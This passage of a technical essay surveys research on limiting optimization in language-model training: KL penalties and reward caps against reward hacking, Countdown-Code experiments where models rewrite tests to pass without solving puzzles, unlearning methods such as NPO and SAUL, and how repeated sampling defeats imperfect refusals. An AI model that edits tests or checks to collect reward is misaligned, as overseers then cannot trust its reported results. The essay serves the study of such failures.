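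A related guarantee shows that distance from the starting policy is expensive too. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the proxy and true reward have a correlation of r on the behavior of a reference policy. Measured in standard deviations, the true reward must then improve by at least

rG − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²),

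where G is the gain in proxy reward and χ² is a divergence that measures how far the policy has moved. With r = 0.8 and G = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.4 if χ² is 8, but −0.2 if χ² is 13. The same rise in the proxy is safe in one case and possibly harmful in the other. If the new policy does things that the reference policy never did, the correlation puts no limit on how bad they could be.

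Applying Karwowski and colleagues' rule to a language model would be difficult. The state includes all the text so far, so nobody could list the frequencies, and estimating them from samples would be noisy and expensive. The developer also needs a reliable estimate of θ. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgment. A developer with those judgments could also use them to compare checkpoints directly, which would probably be less cautious but offer no guarantee.

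### When limiting KL divergence isn't enough

A KL limit restricts how much probability moves, but even a very small movement can matter if the reward model makes enormous errors. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied this problem in 2024. According to Fu and colleagues' summary of the result, KL regularization can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

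A small KL divergence from the reference model can still allow a large gain in proxy reward if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose training takes a set of answers with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference model and raises it to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. If the errors have a light tail, where the chance of an error larger than t is e^−t, a one-in-a-trillion error has a size of about 28, and the average proxy reward rises by 0.028. If the chance is 1/t² instead, an error that rare has a size of one million, and the average rises by 1,000, even if the other 999 answers in every thousand don't improve. How much this matters in practice depends on whether a given reward model's errors have such a heavy tail.

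A KL penalty can still work well. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use one to preserve a reference persona, the character a model adopts under a particular system prompt. The penalty cut hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested and kept the gains in accuracy.

Whether an ordinary KL penalty helps seems to depend on how much hacking there is to prevent. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), compares several versions of Llama2-7B with the paper's best model. On harmlessness prompts, where hacking was more common, adding a KL penalty to the version with an ordinary reward model reduced its losses to the best model from 65.8% of comparisons to 42.8%. On helpfulness prompts, the same penalty increased its losses from 59.8% to 66.3%.

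### Putting a ceiling on the reward

A fixed ceiling on the reward removes the heavy tail. With a ceiling of 5 and an average reward of 0, changing one answer in a thousand could raise the average by at most 0.005.

Fu and colleagues propose a smoother version called preference as reward (PAR). It replaces the reward r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference model's answer to the same prompt and σ is the sigmoid function. The new reward is the reward model's estimated probability that the answer beats the reference answer. Raising the score from 0 to 1 above the reference adds 0.231 to the new reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 above adds only 0.004.

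PAR slows optimization at high scores without setting a hard target, much as focal loss does for likelihood. It also shrinks the advantage of an extreme hack. For example, Fu and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.005. At that weight, if an honest answer scores 5 above the reference and a hack that was equally likely before training scores 10 above it, the best model under PAR would produce the hack about 3.8 times as often as the honest answer. With the unshaped reward, the ratio would be e^1000.

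They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared PAR with seven other defenses. The table shows results after one epoch for most of them. The win rate compares each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for answer length. The second score is out of 10.

| Method | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Score on MT-Bench |
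|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Clipping within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| Log of the centered sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.7 |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 |

Clipping didn't help, probably because its limits follow the running mean of the reward, so the ceiling can rise with the scores. A fixed ceiling did help in a separate test, and so did raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1. Both changes lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate.

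The table compares models from the end of the epoch, which makes PAR look better than it would against early stopping. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that performance stays high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. The reward curve also levels off during that period, so developers can tell when to stop without outside benchmarks. In a second epoch of training, the win rate stayed high under PAR but fell under rescaling and weight averaging.

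PAR may help partly by making training more stable, not only by reducing hacking. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards are harder to predict. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward and ended near 62% with PAR, while DPO reached about 74%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward did slightly better than PAR.

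A lower ceiling on the reward might reduce hacking more. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated preference matched judged quality up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 above the reference, but PAR still gives some additional reward for higher scores. Nobody seems to have tested a ceiling at the point where the reward model becomes less reliable.

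### A separate limit for each reward

Constrained RLHF, which Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2024, does aim for such points. Fu and colleagues describe it as limiting optimization to regions where the reward model is reliable. When training combines several rewards, it sets a separate threshold for each. A single cap on their total would have the same weakness as a flood level on a batch's average loss. If two rewards are each reliable up to 2, a cap of 4 on their sum would still let one reach 4 while the other stayed at 0.

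*IR³* (2026) describes a related constraint whose penalty weight adjusts during training. The method splits the reward into a clean part and a hacking part, and caps the average of the hacking part. The penalty weight rises while that average is above the cap and falls once the average is below it. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty. But because the cap applies to an average, if it allowed hacking on 5% of prompts, the model could hack every time on a particular 5% of them.

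### Choosing when to stop

A developer can also watch for signs of hacking and stop training when they appear, instead of capping the reward. Miao and colleagues train a reward model that compresses each answer into a small set of numbers, keeping only what helps predict human preferences. The answers from before reinforcement learning form a cluster in this space. For each later answer, they calculate the distance from the cluster's center, adjusted for how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. They flag an answer if they expect fewer than 1% of the original answers to be as far away.

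The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as hacking appeared. Miao and colleagues propose using this rise as a signal to stop training. This requires their special reward model, though, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space did not reliably correspond to hacks. GPT-4 labeled answers as hacks by looking for known patterns such as excessive caution and repetition, so the method's performance on less familiar hacks is uncertain.

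A simple limit on the number of training steps is harder to set well. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and records the step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. This step varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem, and also between repeated runs of the same setup. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach this point sooner. Even a prediction based on five full runs was off by 23.5% for the typical step in five more runs of the same setup. The researchers' simulator, fitted to runs of a smaller model, was off by 11.3%. It also helped them choose an order of problems that let training continue 96.6% longer before half of the answers were hacks.

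Longer training doesn't always increase reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), training on easier coding problems led to less hacking, and extending that training from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference. Another option is to restrict the direction of the updates instead of their number, as Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. This delayed hacking in mathematical reasoning.

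### When the demonstrations contain hacks

All these limits measure change from a starting model, so they work less well if that model has already learned to hack. A model that hacks on one problem in a million has to move about 12 nats to hack on 90% of them. A model that starts at one in a hundred can reach 90% by moving less than 4. A KL limit of 10 nats would keep the first model from reaching 90%, but not the second.

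Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this risk with *Countdown-Code*, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test that checks it, and it can edit both. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the arithmetic is right. The model hacks the reward if it passes the test without solving the puzzle.

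The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) were hacks, which o4-mini wrote without being prompted to cheat. They fine-tuned models on this data for five epochs, then used reinforcement learning on new puzzles with the proxy reward.

Only two of eight models learned to hack without the demonstrations. When the demonstrations were included, several of the others began hacking within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked on 96.3% of puzzles, while Llama3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero. Almost no model hacked right after supervised training, so a behavioral test at that stage would have given little warning.

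The demonstrations seem to have taught a particular way to cheat. When Qwen2.5-7B hacked, it nearly always rewrote the test to pass any answer, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number in the solution file instead. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that cheated, among those that passed the visible tests, rose from 3% to 38%.

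The researchers tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Remedy | Hacking | Puzzles actually solved |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hacks from the demonstrations | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |
| Lower reward for hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild instruction not to edit the test | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict instruction not to edit the test | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
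| Inoculation prompting | Almost none without the prompt | Fell early, then partly recovered |

Filtering worked best, and the developer has to do it only once, but it requires checking whether each demonstration solves its puzzle, since the proxy test accepts the hacks. Reducing the reward needs only a program that detects edits to the files. The penalty p, set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, is subtracted from the reward for a hack. If a model solves a puzzle with probability s when it tries honestly, hacking still has a higher expected reward whenever s is below 1 − p. An honest attempt therefore has the higher expected reward only if the model succeeds more than 75% of the time when p = 0.25, or more than 25% of the time when p = 0.75. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more, and increasing them lowered the cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

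Neither of the two most successful remedies involves less optimization. They change the demonstrations or the reward, and then training maximizes as usual.

### Would a looser fit to the demonstrations help?

There seems to be no direct test. Khalifa and colleagues always trained for five epochs, so their results don't show whether one epoch, a flood level or a finite target would have prevented the later hacking. The closest evidence is an experiment with datasets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. With fewer hacks in the data, the models started hacking later, and two of the three hacked less. But this experiment changed what the data contained, not how tightly the models fit the same data.

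Overfitting is probably not the main problem. Even a perfectly calibrated model, trained on unlimited data from the same source, would hack about 1.2% of the time, because the demonstrations contain hacks at that rate. Reinforcement learning can then quickly amplify the hacking. If each step uses 32 puzzles with eight attempts at each, a 1.2% rate gives about three hacks per step. GRPO, which Khalifa and colleagues used, scores each attempt relative to the others on the same puzzle. On a hard puzzle where seven attempts fail and one succeeds by hacking, the hack scores 2.6 standard deviations above average. Reducing the initial rate to a tenth of its value would still give one hack every three or four steps, so a looser fit would have to make hacks extremely rare to do more than delay the problem.

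A loss threshold on each example would keep training on a hack until the model had learned it, but would stop training on honest solutions the model had already learned. The −p loss looks more promising because it barely trains on tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. If the model assigns a 0.1% probability to the token that starts an edit to the test file, the gradient from −p on that token would be about a thousandth of the gradient in ordinary training. The same property makes −p risky for teaching refusals in unfamiliar situations.

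Stopping supervised training early could make hacking more likely. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports hacking when reinforcement learning began from scratch or from an early supervised checkpoint, with rewards rising while success rates stayed low or stagnated. The experiment didn't study demonstrations that contain hacks, but its result is consistent with the arithmetic for penalties, because a model with less practice at the real task has less to gain from attempting it without hacking.

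## How far should the likelihood of an unwanted behavior be pushed down?

Filtering bad examples out of the data only helps before training. If a model has already learned someone's home address or part of a weapon recipe, the developer has to remove it afterwards. Retraining from scratch without that data is the surest way, but it costs too much for a large model, so developers usually fine-tune the existing one. Researchers call this unlearning. The forget set holds the examples to remove, and the retain set holds examples on which the model should keep performing well.

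### Why gradient ascent ruins the model

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which raises the ordinary loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point.

Ascent also pushes a token's score down harder as the token becomes less likely. The strength of the push is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is greatest when p is near zero. Ordinary training, by contrast, slows down near its goal. With a learning rate of 0.1 applied directly to the scores, the loss rises by at least 0.1 nats per step once p is near zero, or at least 100 nats over 1,000 steps.

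Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark with biographies of 200 invented authors. A model is trained on all of them and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10%. Because the authors are invented, a model retrained without their biographies has no information about them, which makes it a good standard of comparison. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a test for differences between the unlearned and retrained models, so a high value means the test didn't detect a difference. Under gradient ascent, forget quality rose briefly, so for a short time the model resembled one that had never seen the data. As training continued, forget quality fell again, while general performance quickly dropped to zero and the answers turned to gibberish.

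*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the loss rises without limit, the weights of the network's last layer or their gradients must also grow without limit. The growth can then spread to earlier layers. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that in linear regression, using gradient ascent to delete a single example mostly harms other examples whose representations point in the same direction. If that carries over to language models, removing a poison recipe would hurt answers about toxicology more than answers about poetry.

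Several methods make gradient ascent more stable but don't determine where it should stop. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a smaller step size on the forget set than on the retain set. Garg and colleagues apply a sine or tanh function to the weights that LoRA adds, so the change can't grow indefinitely. Huang, Wang and colleagues avoid ascent altogether in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026). They train a copy of the model to memorize the unwanted data even better, then move the original in the opposite direction by a distance the developer still has to choose.

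### What a model would know if it had never seen the data

The natural target is the loss that a model trained on everything except the forget set would have on that set. This is far lower than the loss from random guessing, which for the Llama 3 models, with their vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, is ln 128,256, or about 11.8 nats per token. A model trained without any text about an author can still predict much of that text because it was trained on other English.

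Suppose a 20-token answer states an invented author's full name. For a model that wasn't trained on the author's biography, the 15 tokens of routine wording have a loss of 0.2 nats each, and the five tokens of the name have a loss of 6 nats each. The total is 33 nats, or 1.65 per token. Now suppose unlearning raises the average to 10 nats per token, for a total of 200. If the routine words stay as predictable as before, each name token must have a loss of about 39 nats, more than three times the loss from random guessing. Otherwise, the model must have become worse at predicting ordinary English in this context.

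Neither outcome resembles the behavior of a model that never learned the secret name, and the first can reveal it. Someone with a list of possible names could check the probability the model assigns to each and pick out the name whose probability is unusually low.

*FaLW* (2026) defines over-forgetting by comparison with a model retrained without the forget set. A model has over-forgotten an example if the probability it gives the right answer is below the retrained model's by more than a set tolerance. The paper argues that a method with access only to the forget set has no proper stopping condition, because that data doesn't show what the model would have known without it. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) points out that the retrained model can still do well on the forget set when that set resembles the data it kept.

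### Stopping at the level of unseen text

Unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining, so a retrained model is rarely available to set the target. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used a substitute that needs much less compute. They measured the original model's memorization scores on 10,000 passages it had never seen, and stopped gradient ascent once the scores on the forget set were no higher than those.

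Extraction likelihood measures how many 10-token sequences in the model's continuation of a passage also appear in the real continuation, with the passage cut at many different points. Memorization accuracy is the share of the passage's tokens that the model ranks as most likely. Both measures had to fall to their averages for unseen text. The table shows results for forgetting 32 passages of 200 tokens each, averaged over five random samples.

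| GPT-Neo model | Extraction: limit | Extraction: reached | Accuracy: limit | Accuracy: reached | Average on nine benchmarks | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 5.0% | 1.0% | 29.9% | 27.4% | 43.4 to 39.9 | 9.4 to 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 5.7% | 1.9% | 33.3% | 30.4% | 49.8 to 49.7 | 11.5 to 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.5% | 1.6% | 34.0% | 31.0% | 52.3 to 51.9 | 11.5 to 11.1 |

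The accuracy limits are well above zero because a model correctly predicts about a third of the tokens even in text it has never seen. The training barely harmed the largest model, but the smallest lost most of its ability to hold a conversation.

Although the stopping rule was designed around the right target, extraction overshot it, ending at less than a third of the level for unseen text. This was presumably because the rule requires both extraction and accuracy to fall, and accuracy fell more slowly.

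The rule also averages over the forget set, so a few passages could remain memorized while the others fall far below the limit, an objection raised in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024). That paper's method applies gradient ascent only to passages above an unacceptable level of memorization. If the average is still too high after that, it continues with the most memorized passages. Treating the passages one at a time would work less well, because they share phrases and forgetting one affects how well the model remembers the others.

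In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) let training raise the error on the forget set too far, then return to an earlier checkpoint. Their method, SCRUB, trains an image classifier so that its outputs differ from the original model's on the forget set and match them on the retain set, saving a checkpoint every epoch. They then measure the final model's error on held-out images of the same kind as the forgotten ones. The model can only classify these images correctly by generalizing, so this error estimates what a model never trained on the forget set would get on that set. They "rewind" to the checkpoint whose forget-set error is closest to this estimate.

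Rewinding mattered in only one of the four main privacy tests. In that test, an attacker tried to tell forgotten images from images the model had never seen, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack succeeded 65% of the time on the original model and 78% after SCRUB, so forgetting too strongly had made the deleted images easier to identify than doing nothing. With rewinding, the rate was 59%, compared with 54% for a model retrained from scratch.

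### Weakening the push without naming a level

Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, takes the DPO loss and keeps only the rejected answer. For a forget-set answer with probability π now and π_ref before unlearning, the loss is

(2/β) ln[1 + (π/π_ref)^β].

The gradient of negative preference optimization (NPO) is the gradient of plain gradient ascent multiplied by 2/(1 + e^(βd)), where d is how many nats the answer's log-probability has fallen. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.54 after a fall of 10 nats and 0.013 after 50. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes plain gradient ascent.

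NPO's loss can't go below zero, but it reaches zero only when the answer's probability does, so NPO has no finite target for the log-probability. It lowers the log-probability much more slowly than gradient ascent does. If gradient ascent lowers it by 1 nat per step, the total decrease is 1,000 nats after 1,000 steps and 10,000 nats after 10,000. Under the same assumption, NPO lowers it by about 53 nats and 76 nats, respectively. On the TOFU benchmark, this was slow enough for NPO to give reasonable results when forgetting 50% of the data, while earlier methods struggled with 10%.

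In practice, NPO stops lowering the likelihood roughly where the multiplier becomes negligible, and that point depends on things the developer probably never considered, such as answer length. A fall of 50 nats is 5 nats per token for a 10-token answer but only 0.5 for a 100-token one.

How far to push an answer's likelihood down also depends on where it started, a problem that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, call reference model bias. Suppose a model never trained on either of two answers would give each a total loss of 60 nats. The model being corrected has memorized the first strongly, with a loss of 5, and the second weakly, with a loss of 50. Once both losses have risen by 10 nats, the second answer has reached 60, but NPO still pushes it down at 54% of its initial strength. Once both have risen by 50, the second has overshot by 40 nats and the first is still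 5 short, but NPO has almost stopped pushing on either.

SimNPO drops NPO's reference model and uses the current loss per token, ℓ. Ignoring a factor for length, it multiplies the gradient used in gradient ascent by 2/(1 + e^(βℓ − γ)), where γ is an adjustable offset. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the multiplier is 0.95 at a loss of 0.1 nats, 0.09 at 3 nats, and 0.00002 at the level of random guessing. The multiplier is half its maximum at ℓ = γ/β, so a developer could choose γ to put that point near the loss of a never-trained model. But developers often leave γ at zero, according to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025).

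On TOFU, Fan and colleagues report that SimNPO comes closer than NPO to the behavior of a retrained model. Two other papers report opposite failures. *Unlearning That Lasts* found that SimNPO drifts far from the original model and badly damages its general performance, even with a retain loss. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) found that SimNPO preserved general performance but barely forgot anything. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, its forgetting score rose from 0.19 to 0.25, while a retrained model scores 0.69. Without a stated target likelihood, a method can push too far or not far enough, depending on its settings.

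### SAUL: a required level of forgetting

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, state the level outright. Their method minimizes the loss on the retain set, subject to the condition that the loss on the forget set is at least α. Retain-set training runs throughout. A multiplier λ controls ascent on the forget set, and after each batch it becomes

λ⁺ = max[0, λ + μ(α − L_f)],

where L_f is the forget loss and μ sets how fast λ reacts. While the forget loss is too low, λ grows and ascent gets stronger. When the loss is above α, λ shrinks, and once it reaches zero the forget-side update switches off completely.

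For example, with α = 3, μ = 0.1 and a starting λ of 0, successive forget losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.8 raise λ to 0.25, 0.40 and 0.42. If the loss then stays at 4, λ falls to 0.32, 0.22, 0.12, 0.02 and 0. Ascent therefore continues for four updates after the model has met the target. If retain-set training later pulls the forget loss back below 3, λ grows again. Unlike flooding, SAUL does not train the model to make the forgotten text more likely when the loss is too high.

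In a short run, ascent could switch off late or not at all. On the smallest TOFU task, the step size for λ was 0.001, so being 1 nat over the target lowers λ by only 0.001 per update. If an epoch is one pass over the 40 questions, ten epochs in batches of eight give only 50 updates. SAUL also uses a version of Adam, so lowering λ may weaken ascent less than the formula suggests.

SAUL also keeps separate optimizer statistics for forgetting and retaining. It measures the forget loss after moving the weights slightly in the direction that would best restore the forgotten text, and the loss must stay above α even after that move.

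Choi and colleagues also added the forget-side limit to other methods. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained to forget 1% of TOFU's invented authors. The score combines accuracy, as judged by GPT-5.1, on the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. The original model scored 81.9. Every method in the table almost entirely stopped the model from giving the answers it was trained to forget.

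| Method | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate optimizers only | 61.9 | 64.8 |
| Sharp Min–Max | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| Relearning-resilient unlearning | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| SAUL without the nudged weights | 61.2 | 66.0 |
| SAUL | 57.3 | 72.8 |

The limit helped in every row, and helped most in full SAUL. Nearly all of that gain came from questions about real authors, where the score rose from 41 to 71. Ascent without a limit would be expected to hurt performance on neighboring questions like these.

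With a 3-billion-parameter model, the limit added 3.0, 0.4 and 8.3 points to SAUL's score when the model was trained to forget 1%, 5% and 10% of authors, respectively. On the smaller model, with 10% of authors to forget, Sharp Min–Max with the limit scored 82.0 and SAUL scored 76.9, so the evidence for the limit is stronger than the evidence for SAUL as a whole. All the TOFU runs lasted ten epochs, so they don't show how much simply stopping training earlier would have achieved.

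WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Choi and colleagues used the first two subjects and tuned each method until accuracy was near 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. SAUL lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.7% to 26.8% in biology and from 44.0% to 25.1% in cybersecurity. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 58.1% to 54.2%. With another method, BLUR, it fell to 54.0%, so SAUL had no real advantage on MMLU.

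MUSE measures how well a model forgets news articles or the Harry Potter books. Its privacy score is zero when an attacker would learn no more from the model than from one retrained without those texts, and negative when the model still shows signs of having been trained on them.

| Model | Word-for-word recall of the books | Knowledge of the books | Privacy score | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
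| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| SAUL | 0.0 | 0.8 | −16.7 | 48.3 |

Choi and colleagues describe their principle as forgetting enough but no more than necessary. SAUL forgot much more about the books than necessary, compared with a model retrained without them. The retrained model scored 28.9 on questions about the books, while SAUL scored close to zero. SAUL also lost more than a quarter of the knowledge it should have kept. Yet its privacy score remained negative, which means it still showed some signs of having been trained on the books and, by that measure, had forgotten too little.

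The combination was reversed on MUSE News. Choi and colleagues tuned the methods to a knowledge score of about 30, close to the retrained model's 33, but at least two of the four methods ended with privacy scores above +100. Those scores are about as far from zero as the original model's −99.8, but positive instead of negative.

### Where SAUL's threshold came from

Choi and colleagues chose α by searching values from 5 to 30 on TOFU for those that brought word overlap with the true answers down to around 0.03, rather than taking it from a retrained model. They chose 10 for full SAUL and 30 for the version without nudged weights. If α is an average per token, as it appears to be, 10 is close to the 11.8 nats of random guessing and 30 is far above it.

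An overlap of 0.03 is too low to represent ignorance. In one example, SAUL's model is asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City and gives an invented name, Leila Al-Sabah, as a fluent model that lacks the information should. The answer still has an overlap of about 0.2 with the reference answer because both contain ordinary words such as "full name". For the average to be 0.02, most of the other answers must have shared almost no wording with their references.

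The thresholds don't transfer between tasks either. Choi and colleagues used 0.0015 for WMDP and 55 for MUSE Books, where the forget loss is on a different scale. They acknowledge that the best value may depend on the dataset, model and metric.

They also propose a threshold that is easier to interpret. For each token in an answer, the margin is the correct token's probability minus that of the most likely alternative, and greedy decoding departs from the answer wherever the margin is negative. They build a smooth function of these margins that never exceeds the share of answers the model fails to reproduce exactly, so requiring the function to be at least 0.95 guarantees that the model fails on at least 95% of them. This ties the target to the model's behavior, but the requirement is weak because changing a single word counts as a failure.

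### Constraining the retain side instead

Primal-dual unlearning, from Entesari and colleagues, trains a model to forget as much as possible while keeping the retain loss no more than a set percentage above the original model's. A multiplier on the retain loss grows when the loss exceeds that limit and shrinks when it doesn't, so the forgetting objective stays active throughout training.

The forget loss has a finite target. At each position, the loss is the squared difference between the highest token score and the average score, so it is zero only when every token is equally likely. For a Llama 3 model, that means a negative log-likelihood of 11.8 nats per token. This target is stable, but it is the wrong one if the aim is to resemble a model that never saw the data.

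On TOFU, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 10% of authors to forget, the method scored 0.91 for forgetting, against 0.69 for a retrained model, and had slightly better general performance. But another model rated the fluency of its answers 7.8 out of 10, compared with 9.7 after retraining. Entesari and colleagues attribute the lower fluency to the model no longer making coherent predictions about the forgotten authors. On MUSE News, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method preserved less of the knowledge it was meant to keep than any of the four rival methods in their comparison.

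The choice between the two constraints depends on which quantity the developer can specify in advance. A company that can't accept more than a 2% loss in general performance would constrain the retain side, while one whose regulator demanded a certain standard of removal would constrain the forget side. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, SAUL did better than primal-dual unlearning when forgetting 1% of authors (72.8 against 66.2, with far fewer leaked answers), and the two methods were about equal at 10%.

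### Does a high loss mean the knowledge is gone?

The forget loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to certain sentences. A model can assign a sentence a very low probability and still contain the information that the sentence expresses. For instance, unlearning might change only the last step, in which the model turns an internal representation of a fact into words. Some researchers therefore examine the representations directly, as *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) does.

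Relearning is a more practical test. Fan and colleagues cite several studies in which unlearned models recovered the unlearned material after a little training on part of the forget set, or reproduced it under adversarial prompts. Some relearning is expected, since a model that had never seen a fact would also learn it from training. The comparison should therefore use facts left out of the relearning data. If an unlearned model regains those facts and a model never trained on them doesn't, unlearning hadn't removed them.

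A higher forget loss might not prevent relearning. Entesari and colleagues suggest that over-forgetting can even make relearning easier, because the forgetting isn't uniform. SAUL's nudged weights partly address this by keeping the loss high under small changes to the model, but relearning can change the weights more than that. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee protection against recovery attacks.

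Matching the retrained model on one statistic doesn't guarantee that a model has forgotten the data either. When Choi and colleagues reran BLUR, it reproduced its published forget quality on TOFU, but the model still answered 36% of the forget-set questions correctly, and 49% when the questions were reworded.

### Privacy, hazardous knowledge and conduct

For privacy, the right target is the behavior of a model never trained on the data, because if the unlearned model behaves the same way, an attacker can't tell whether a person's data were ever in the training set. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that other purposes need other targets, and that a model that has learned a harmful bias should never give the biased answers.

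Hazardous knowledge doesn't fit neatly into either case. A model that never read the dangerous documents might still work out some of their contents from textbooks, much as the retrained MUSE model could answer questions about books missing from its training data. If it could answer 40% of the questions about a weapon that way, a model trained to match it would still be able to answer 40% of them. A developer might reasonably want a lower rate, and the privacy objection mostly doesn't apply, because people already know that developers try to remove such material.

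Accuracy at the level of guessing, which Choi and colleagues used as the target for WMDP, is a better target than zero. If a model always rates the right answer to a four-option question as least likely, an attacker can identify that answer as reliably as if the model had given it.

Setting a target likelihood is harder still for conduct such as deception. TOFU, WMDP and MUSE all test what a model knows. The bias experiments of Kurmanji and colleagues come somewhat closer to testing conduct, but they used image classifiers, where the unwanted behavior is a particular label on a particular picture. Deception has no such fixed form. There is also no obvious way to tell how likely it would be under a model never trained on it, because any large body of human writing contains many lies. A useful model also has to understand deception well enough to recognize a scam.

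A target likelihood for deceptive texts would also miss most of the behavior. Suppose a model deceives a user 10% of the time, using 1,000 wordings with a probability of 0.01% each. If unlearning drives the 50 wordings in the forget set to zero probability, the model still deceives about 9.5% of the time, or up to 10% if the freed probability goes to other lies. Raising the loss on those 50 texts further would make no difference.

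SAUL's controller can use measures of forgetting other than the loss, so in principle a developer could set a limit on the rate of deception itself. The developer would then need to detect deception reliably in the model's own answers, and training against an imperfect detector brings back reward hacking.

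## What reliability is lost by stopping short?

If a model refuses a harmful request in 95% of independent samples, someone who asks 100 times has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer. At a refusal rate of 99.9%, the chance is 9.5%, and it falls below 1% only at a refusal rate of about 99.99%.

A loss target could hardly separate a 95% refusal rate from a 99.9% one. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, raising that token's probability from 95% to 99.9% lowers the average loss over a 50-token refusal by only 0.001 nats per token. The last few percent are also the slowest to learn. With plain gradient descent on that token's score alone, going from 95% to 99.9% takes about 47 times as many steps as going from 50% to 95%.

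The 99.4% figure is correct only if every attempt has the same 5% chance of failing. If the model instead always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the others, a person who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 5% chance of seeing a failure. But this model is easier to break for an attacker who can search for the prompts that fail.

### When a lower temperature hides the shortfall

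A 95% refusal rate means odds of 19 to 1 in favor of refusal. If the model is choosing between just two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 squares these odds to 361 to 1. The model then refuses 99.7% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 24%. With greedy decoding, the model always refuses.

But a lower temperature favors the most likely token. If the model refuses a disguised request only 40% of the time, the refusal rate falls to 31% at a temperature of 0.5 and to zero under greedy decoding. The rate can fall even when the model refuses more often than not. Suppose three refusal openings have a probability of 22% each and one compliant opening has 34%. The refusal rate is 66% at a temperature of 1, 56% at 0.5 and zero under greedy decoding. Training that keeps refusals varied, as some of the diversity-preserving losses do, could therefore make greedy decoding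 less safe.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harmful output greedy decoding can miss. The paper tests five safety-trained models on 313 undisguised harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples at temperature 1 |
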